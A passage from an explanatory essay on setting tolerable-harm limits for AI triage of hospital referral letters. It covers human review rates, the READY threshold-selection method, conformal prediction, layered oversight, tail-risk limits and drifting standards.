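The ratio test has a weakness in critical domains because a large enough benefit can justify any harm. If the hospital weighed saved hours of work against delayed cancer patients, enough hours would outweigh any number of patients. Simon's own version suits oversight better because it requires an option to reach the aspiration level on each thing that matters. The hospital could require the system to put at least 90 in 100 letters in the right category and, separately, to put no more than one in 1,000 urgent patients in the routine queue, however much time it saves.

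It would then estimate how each possible arrangement affects patients, including the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose the AI system sorts 100 letters and gets 25 wrong. It passes 40 doubtful letters to a doctor, including 20 of the 25 it got wrong.

| | Right among the 60 the AI sorts alone | Right among the 40 passed on | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Perfect reviewer | 55 | 40 | 95 |
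| Reviewer who corrects half the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct letters | 55 | 29 | 84 |
| Same reviewer, but correcting 80% of the errors | 55 | 35 | 90 |

Even a perfect doctor can't raise accuracy above 95%, because five of the errors never reach her. A doctor who catches half of the errors that do reach her corrects ten letters and spoils one, which leaves the hospital six correct letters short of its target of 90.

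Sending her more letters wouldn't help. By the break-even formula, a reviewer with her rates raises the total only where more than about 9% of letters are wrong, and just over 8% of the remaining 60 are. If she read all 100, the total would drop slightly, to 83.75. Picking letters better wouldn't be enough either. If the system passed her only the 25 wrong letters, she would correct 12.5 on average and the total would be 87.5. To reach 90 with this AI system, the hospital would have to raise the share of errors its doctors catch to 80%, or to a little less with better picking. With the rates of the dermatologists who used CORA, the total would be about 80.

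### Choosing the cheapest rule that passes

The fullest recent version of this approach comes from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to organisations that build and use AI. The company gains if businesses believe that testing can make AI agents fit for use, so its assumptions deserve a close look. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and the method works as follows:

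1. Run the agent on cases with known answers. For each one, record whether the agent was right and how confident it said it was.
2. On half of the cases, try out different confidence thresholds. Under each threshold, a person reviews every case in which the agent's confidence is lower.
3. Pick the cheapest threshold that reaches the reliability target with a margin to spare. If every review costs the same, this is the one with the fewest reviews.
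4. Freeze that rule and test it on the other half of the cases. It passes only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, still reaches the target.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × r,

where c is the share of cases that nobody reviews, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. For the referral letters and the doctor who catches half the errors, this is 0.6 × 55/60 + 0.4 × 29/40, or 84%.

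The final test matters because a threshold can do well on one set of cases partly by luck. When the researchers chose thresholds with no margin, only 46% of the rules passed on the new cases, compared with 95% when they used a margin of five percentage points. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% against a target of 76% with people reviewing only 10.9% of cases, but it failed because its true score could easily have been below the target.

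Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, which are checks of past patient records. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence in the record and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell".

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better, so fewer of the reviews went to answers that were already right. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two and might have chosen GPT-5.4, which needs about a third more review.

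A single comparison of this kind can mislead, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right 66.4% of the time, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether an answer was right. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen used few distinct confidence values in the relevant range, so the nearest threshold that met the target far exceeded it.

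### What READY assumes about reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without having anyone review cases, that 90% of the reviewed cases would end up right, then recalculated their results with other percentages.

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end up right | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

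With perfect reviewers, the difference between the two systems almost disappeared. With reviewers at 80%, nine of the 16 systems met the target only by sending every case to a person. The gap that Chatrath and colleagues emphasise therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the AI systems.

A 90% success rate for reviewers is an optimistic assumption if half of the escalated cases are wrong, as with the referral letters. A doctor who wrongly overrides 5% of correct letters would have to catch 85% of the errors to reach 90%. Auditors with the full patient record and enough time might manage that. But the cases an agent is unsure about are probably also harder for people, and the calculation uses the same success rate for easy and hard cases.

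The method also gives the lowest success rate at which each rule would still pass, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could check whether its own reviewers reach that rate on escalated cases before it lets the agent close any audit alone.

The 76% target was low. It allows nearly one wrong verdict in four, and three of the systems reached 75.7% without any help. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This follows largely from the set-up, because the five-point margin raises the requirement to 90%, the highest accuracy the assumed reviewers can reach. About a fifth of all runs contained a serious fault in how the agent had reached its verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures even if the verdict was right, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. So the study is good evidence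 that the procedure can expose differences between systems, but it gives little reason to think that the audits were ready for use in a critical domain.

### Deciding which cases a person sees

All of this depends on escalating the right cases. A confidence threshold can do this even if the scores aren't calibrated, as long as wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. If a system gave every right answer a score of 60% and every wrong one 50%, the scores would be poor estimates of its accuracy, but a threshold between them would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. MASAI worked on a similar principle, except that one radiologist still read the examinations with low risk scores.

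A rule can also escalate cases by type, whatever the system's confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tested one that sent every "can't tell" verdict to a person. On average, it needed slightly less review than escalating by confidence alone (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. This was because "can't tell" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, while other verdicts were right 76% of the time. The hospital could use the same approach for letters that mention a child or a previous cancer. This kind of rule doesn't depend on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty, but somebody has to know beforehand which types of case are risky.

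*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives each case a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. To keep the right category in the set for at least 90% of letters, the hospital would take these steps:

1. Collect 99 old letters that doctors have already put in the right category, and note the probability the system gives to that category for each.
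2. Find the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For each new letter, include every category to which the system gives at least 20%.

A letter that the system rates 55% urgent, 35% soon and 10% routine gets the set "urgent or soon", so it goes to a doctor. A letter rated 93% routine gets a set with only that category, which the hospital accepts. With n old letters and a tolerated miss rate of α, the cut-off is the probability at rank α(n + 1) from the bottom, with the rank rounded down. The sets contain the correct category 90% of the time on average even if the AI system is poor, because a poor system gets larger sets and so escalates more letters. This requires the new letters to be so similar to the old ones that someone who shuffled them together couldn't tell which were which.

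The guarantee covers all letters, not just the ones the hospital accepts. Suppose 60 letters in 100 get a set with one category, and all ten misses fall among them. Then one accepted letter in six is wrong, even though the method has met its guarantee. The average can also hide a high error rate for one group of patients. If a tenth of the letters concern children, the system could miss half of theirs and still meet the guarantee by missing fewer than 6% of the rest. A hospital that wants to limit errors among accepted letters should therefore measure those errors directly, as READY does, and measure them separately for children if it has enough of their letters.

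### Who watches the limit

A doctor who reads 40 escalated letters can't tell whether the hospital is keeping within its limit, because she doesn't see the other 60. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which helps to identify who could check this. In *real-time* oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as the doctor does. In *systemic* oversight, someone reviews results from many cases for problems such as drifting accuracy, and has the system retrained or the work reorganised. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces the law and the hospital's contracts, and can use patients' complaints to demand changes.

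People in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they pass on problems they can't solve themselves. One person may work in more than one layer. If the doctor notices that the system keeps misreading letters from one clinic, she can correct those she sees and alert the people in the systemic layer, who can correct the cause. The systemic layer matters most for the hospital's limit. If the system sorts 60 of the 100 letters that arrive each week alone, and a second doctor checks ten of those 60, she will have checked 520 after a year. That is enough to estimate the system's error rate on the letters it sorts alone to within two or three percentage points.

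Gaube and colleagues tried a planning template based on these layers on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It exposed weaknesses in the plans, such as two overseers in hiring who might each leave the work to the other. But Gaube and colleagues didn't measure whether organisations using the template prevent more harm.

The people in these layers can also be incompetent or have reasons to ignore problems. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote the framework, has proposed six principles for dealing with this. They draw on *institutionalised distrust*, an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions assume that officials might not deserve trust. Laux applies the idea to the people who oversee AI, mainly in public bodies.

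| Principle | What it could mean for the referral letters |
|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital gives its reasons for using the system, with test results showing that its doctors catch enough errors |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors change regularly, so none of them depends on pleasing the supplier to get the next contract |
| Collective decisions | A panel approves changes to the threshold, not one manager |
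| Limited competence of institutions | No single body has unlimited power over the system, and different overseers check one another |
| Justiciability and accountability | Patients can challenge a decision and hold someone to account for poor oversight |
| Transparency | The hospital publishes how oversight works, how well it performs and whether AI helps to carry it out |

The principles can conflict. Rotation may make auditing more honest but less expert, because an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. Laux doubts that the AI Act's rule that two people must check each biometric match improves judgment much, because two are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out. He suggests adding a third. The principles come from democratic theory, not from trials, so they are best seen as precautions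 whose effects still need measuring.

### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

The hospital cannot use a formula to decide whether 90 letters in 100 is enough. Chatrath and colleagues leave the target to each organisation and don't derive their 76% from any estimate of harm. The managers who choose the number also have a conflict of interest, because they benefit from the savings while patients bear the consequences of errors. Critics could fairly say that satisficing presents a political decision as an engineering one.

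However, every arrangement tolerates some harm, including one in which overworked doctors sort all the letters by hand. Writing down the limit at least gives patients something definite to object to. The hospital could sensibly start by measuring how often its doctors make each kind of mistake without AI, and requiring that no kind becomes more frequent. This wouldn't help where current practice is already unacceptable, and it can't settle disputes about values, such as which definition of fairness the system should meet. For those disputes, the people affected need to help set the limit, much as Green wants public approval before an agency uses an algorithm. Patients would have little reason to accept a limit that managers set in private, even if it were just as measurable.

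### Rare disasters

A limit on average harm can still allow catastrophic harm to an individual patient. Suppose that under one arrangement, 100 of every 1,000 patients wait slightly too long and each suffers one unit of harm. Under another, one of every 1,000 patients has pressure on the spinal cord, waits for months and suffers 100 units. Both arrangements average 0.1 units of harm per patient, but few people would consider them equally acceptable.

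Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second limit based on *conditional value at risk*, the average harm among the worst-affected cases. Among the worst-affected 1% of patients, or ten in every 1,000, the average harm is one unit under the first arrangement and ten under the second. A hospital that capped this average at five units would reject the second arrangement.

The measure needs data that hospitals seldom have. In a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases. If none of the 375 patients suffers a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one in 125. Chatrath and colleagues say that when the sample is too small, the result should be "insufficient evidence", and that nobody should relax the limit to get a pass. Their own clinical results use only the share of correct verdicts, so those results don't test this part of the method.

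Some disasters are too rare to measure, so it is better to take away the system's power to cause them. The hospital could let the AI system move patients up the queue but never down. The system would save less work, and patients could still wait longer when others moved ahead of them, but no urgent patient would be moved down because the system wrongly labelled her case routine. Ginkgo's staff used a similar restriction when they controlled which ingredients the robots could reach.

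### Errors the system is sure about

If a system refers cases to a person only when its confidence is low, nobody reviews the cases where it is confident and wrong. In the clinical audits, between 16% and 26% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the system, even in the half of cases where the system was most confident. "No" verdicts were right 66% of the time and "yes" verdicts 86%, but the systems' average stated confidence was about 89% for both.

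Random checks mainly help future patients. The second doctor who checks ten of every 60 unescalated letters sees only a sixth of the confident errors. But she learns how many there are and what they have in common, and the hospital can turn a pattern into a new rule, such as requiring a doctor to read every letter about back pain with numbness. The hospital could also escalate letters on which a second AI system disagrees with the first, provided that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Some confident errors will still remain, and the hospital has to count them against its limit. If they reach the limit, it must escalate more letters, but the table of 100 letters shows that this may not help.

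### Changed conditions

Chatrath and colleagues split a single set of cases at random, so the half they used for testing differed only by chance from the half they used for choosing thresholds. Another hospital, or the same hospital next winter, may be quite different, and the test result may not hold there. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and tie each result to a particular version of the agent, its tools and the patient population. If any of these changes materially, somebody has to run the agent again and repeat the test. They leave open how to detect a gradual change early enough.

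The hospital can borrow from Goodrich and colleagues' account of driving. A driver may leave cruise control on as long as it is good enough, even if something else would be better, but she must take over as soon as it isn't. Similarly, approval could lapse on a fixed date, when the supplier updates the model, or when the random checks show too many errors. A sudden change in the share of escalated letters should also prompt a check. If the share rises from 40% to 60%, the doctors have 50% more to read and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. A fall could mean that the system has become overconfident about a new kind of patient.

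Taking over also requires doctors who can still sort letters unaided and have time to do it. A hospital that has cut those posts can't in practice withdraw its approval, even if its rules allow it.

### Standards that slip

Cost pressure is probably the most serious threat to this approach, because it affects every number in the calculation. Goodrich and colleagues say that a decision-maker who finds no acceptable option must either acquire a new skill or lower its expectations by reducing b. Lowering expectations is reasonable for someone choosing a restaurant, but if a hospital lowers its standard whenever a system fails to meet it, the standard won't rule out any system.

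A manager who wants fewer reviewers can leave the official target unchanged and assume that reviewers succeed more often. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the assumed success rate of reviewers from 80% to 90%, without new evidence about anyone's performance, the average share of cases needing review fell from 76% to 53%. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may also reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If they do, the real success rate falls while the assumed one stays the same.

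The method offers a partial defence by requiring the organisation to fix its target, assumptions and rule before it sees the final test results. If the rule fails, the organisation needs fresh cases before it can try again. Measured reviewer rates would remove the most convenient assumption. Laux's principles suggest that the department that saves the money shouldn't be able to change the limit by itself. The hospital can also leave itself some room. READY minimises cost once reliability is sufficient, so it picks a rule with little to spare beyond its margin. Simon's idea of satisficing doesn't require this, because it accepts any arrangement that meets the standard, including one with an extra doctor for bad weeks.

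These defences work only if someone has the power to say no and keeps using it. An organisation under enough pressure can weaken its panel, its auditors and its targets one after another, and each step may look small. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if the hospital had to publish its limit and its measured error rates every year.

### When no arrangement is acceptable

Sometimes no rule passes. In the clinical audits, no rule could exceed 90% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, because the AI systems never did better than that even on the cases they were surest about. A hospital that needed 95% would have to find better reviewers, give them better evidence or narrow the task. If it can't do any of these, it shouldn't use the system. Gaube and colleagues list what to do where meaningful oversight isn't achievable as an open question. Satisficing gives a fairly clear answer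 in at least three situations:

- Every arrangement the hospital can afford, including review of every case, causes more harm in testing than the limit allows.
- The tests can't show whether the harm stays within the limit, perhaps because the feared disaster is too rare to measure and no restriction can prevent it.
- The only acceptable arrangement has people redo all the work, so the system adds cost and no benefit.

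The second situation will be common with AI agents that act quickly across many computer systems. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee some of these agents in real time, and say they might need guardrails before anyone switches them on. If the guardrails can't exclude the worst outcomes, a good record on ordinary tasks isn't enough to justify using the agent where those outcomes are possible.

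Refusing a system is easiest where people can do without it. A stadium can check tickets without recognising faces, and an army can hold its fire, but the hospital can't stop sorting referral letters. If its doctors working alone also exceed the limit, the hospital has to use the least harmful arrangement available, with or without AI, and admit that this falls short of the standard. Without that admission, people will come to treat the emergency arrangement as an approved one.

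A refusal need not be permanent. For a system that forecasts whether a cancer will return within five years, the hospital can record the forecasts without showing them to doctors or patients, so they can't influence treatment. After five years, the hospital can compare the forecasts with what happened and set a threshold if an acceptable one exists. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the model, and the hospital will have to decide how far the old results apply to the new one.
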